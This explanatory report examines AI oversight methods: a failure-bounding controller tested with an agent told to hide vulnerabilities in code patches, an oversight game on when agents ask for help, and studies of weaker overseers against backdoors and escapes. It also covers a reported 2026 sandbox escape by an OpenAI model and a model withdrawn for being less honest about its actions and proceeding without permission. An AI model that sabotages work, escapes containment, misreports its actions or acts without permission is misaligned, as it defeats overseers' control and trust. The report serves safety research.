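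The proof uses the fact that above some level, call it L, the default always wins and causes no harm, so λ can't rise much beyond L. Since each failure pushes λ up, this also limits the number of failures. Over the first T actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting level. If L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the second term is 11/T. With a 5% target, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 6% after 1,100.

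The theorem requires a default that is always harmless and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. Someone must also find out after each action whether it did harm, which may be the hardest condition to meet in an office. If this information arrives up to d actions late, the limit on the failure rate over T actions rises by d/T. If the firm gets ten invoices a day and can take up to 30 days to discover a fraud, d is 300, and reducing this increase to one percentage point would take 30,000 invoices, or more than eight years. If the owner notices only half of the failures, the system limits the observed rate to 5%, but the true rate can be 10%.

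Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, for 9,000 calls in total. The last column of the table, a comparison the researchers didn't make, gives the share of issues solved by a system that picks at random between the most and least thorough patches, without input from the overseers, in proportions that produce the same share of vulnerabilities.

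| Method | Patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. With a 5% target, however, it solved only half as many issues as the agent did without oversight, and barely more than the random mix. The overseers seem to have helped little in telling good patches from bad ones. But the random mix requires knowing in advance how often the agent cheats, whereas the controller adjusts by itself. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the failure rate stayed within about two points of the target. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold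 overshot the target substantially.

The agent lost less reward in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as before. With a 5% target, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward was 27% lower. A language model judged which actions were violations.

Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the formula shows why. In the example above, the term 11/T allows up to 11 failures in total even if the target is zero. That might be acceptable for misfiled letters, but one lost contract may be too many. The rare states that random sampling misses in Nayebi's bound are a problem here too, because the controller becomes more cautious only after harm is done.

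### An agent that decides when to ask

Each time the system falls back on the default, the owner may have to do the work herself. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati let the agent learn when it needs her. At each step, a fixed model proposes an action, and a control layer around it either goes ahead or asks the owner. At the same time, she decides whether to trust it or check. She can change the action only if the layer asked and she checked.

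The guarantee is that if the agent gains by going ahead where it used to ask, the owner doesn't lose. This holds under two conditions. The first is that the two are playing a potential game, which means that when either player changes their own behaviour, a shared quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. The owner's value is then the potential plus a term that her own behaviour can't affect. The second condition is that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less.

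Suppose the agent gains 3 by going ahead. The potential then rises by 3, so the owner gains at least 3 if the second condition holds. But if the agent's questions were keeping her informed about her business, losing them might reduce her private part by 5. The second condition would then fail, and she would end up 2 worse off even though the agent gained 3.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the owner the same reward. The result is then true by definition, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. The theorem therefore assumes that their interests already agree and shows that the agent's wish for autonomy won't change that. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by up to κ per step, the owner can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, even a small difference of κ = 0.1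 allows a loss of up to 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for a safety violation in one of the paper's tests.

That test used a grid world in which lava appeared on the agent's usual route after its training. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The agent learned to cross without touching lava and asked for help on 28% of its steps.

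The second test used office-like tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the owner at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, so it failed to ask at about six in every thousand risky steps. A task with two risky steps and six safe ones would involve about 2.2 questions. A language model played the owner, so the test doesn't show how a tired person would behave. Training ran for up to 3,200 practice tasks, and someone has to play the owner in each. The researchers also had to specify in advance how likely and how serious harm was at each risky step.

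### Overseers that are weaker than the agent

Both of these methods rely on an overseer who can recognise danger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games between a guard and an opponent. Depending on the game, the guard has to find a killer among villagers, pick the right side in a debate, spot a hidden backdoor in a program, or keep a fictional AI system from escaping. They rated the players with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games out of eleven.

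The trends in these results give estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the killer, 10.0% for the backdoor and 9.4% for the escape. A judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight.

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a guard beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. Against an opponent 400 points ahead, the guard wins 50% of the time. With a halfway step, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, the overall chance of success drops to 56%, since every stage has to succeed.

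The numbers measure average play by models that are now old and were prompted to misbehave. The backdoors were simple, and more capable models were better at writing ones that worked but not at hiding them. The differences between the games may generalize better than the percentages. In debate and in the escape game, more capable guards did better, while more capable opponents did not. In the backdoor game, capability helped the attacker more than the defender. Nayebi's argument fits the backdoor game better than the other two, because there the weakness of real overseers matters more as models improve.

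### An escape in July 2026

Researchers controlled the settings for all of these tests. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer system where a program can run without affecting anything outside.

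The payment program, the rewinding protocol and calibrated conservatism all depend on a boundary of this kind. Calibrated conservatism does because it can restrain only the actions that pass through the boundary. When an agent gets around the boundary, the guarantee no longer applies, and the proof includes no way to detect this.

After the incident, the company moved to training its most capable models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models now try to break out of their sandboxes, reach the internet, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These attacks directly test the assumption of a closed boundary, but they can reveal only the gaps that the attacking models can find. In September, after a first round of tighter controls, another agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street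 Journal report of this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour.

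### What a safety case has to prove

A developer who can't prove that a whole system is safe can still set out the reasons for believing that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A theorem can support one part of a safety case. Suppose the firm claims that its agent will not send money to a fraudster. Besides the proof about the payment program, the firm needs attack tests, records and observation to argue that the agent can't bypass the program, that nobody can forge a signature, and that the owner doesn't sign everything she is given. If the proof and these three arguments each have at most a 1% chance of failing, the whole case has at most a 4% chance of failing, even if the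 failures are related. The safety case shows critics which of these figures to question.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the tests. They would track whether models notice they are being tested, and stop training when this passes a set threshold. They would also attack their own sandboxes, keep records that no agent can alter, and run a monitor that can pause training automatically.

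None of the measures in this report is a mathematical proof about the trained model. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when employees or customers use the finished model. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. thezvi thought the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

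Testing alone would take a long time to show that an AI agent meets the safety standards of aviation. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit for aircraft of one fatality per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious harm no more often than that, a firm would need to test it for about 300,000 hours with no serious harm. That would take one agent 34 years, though a thousand copies running at once could finish in under two weeks. But if all the copies worked in the same simulated office, their tests might all miss the same problem.

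Holding a model back takes much less evidence than releasing it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. To release a model, the developer has to argue that its test results will hold in situations it didn't test, and the measures OpenAI proposed in September leave that step to judgment.
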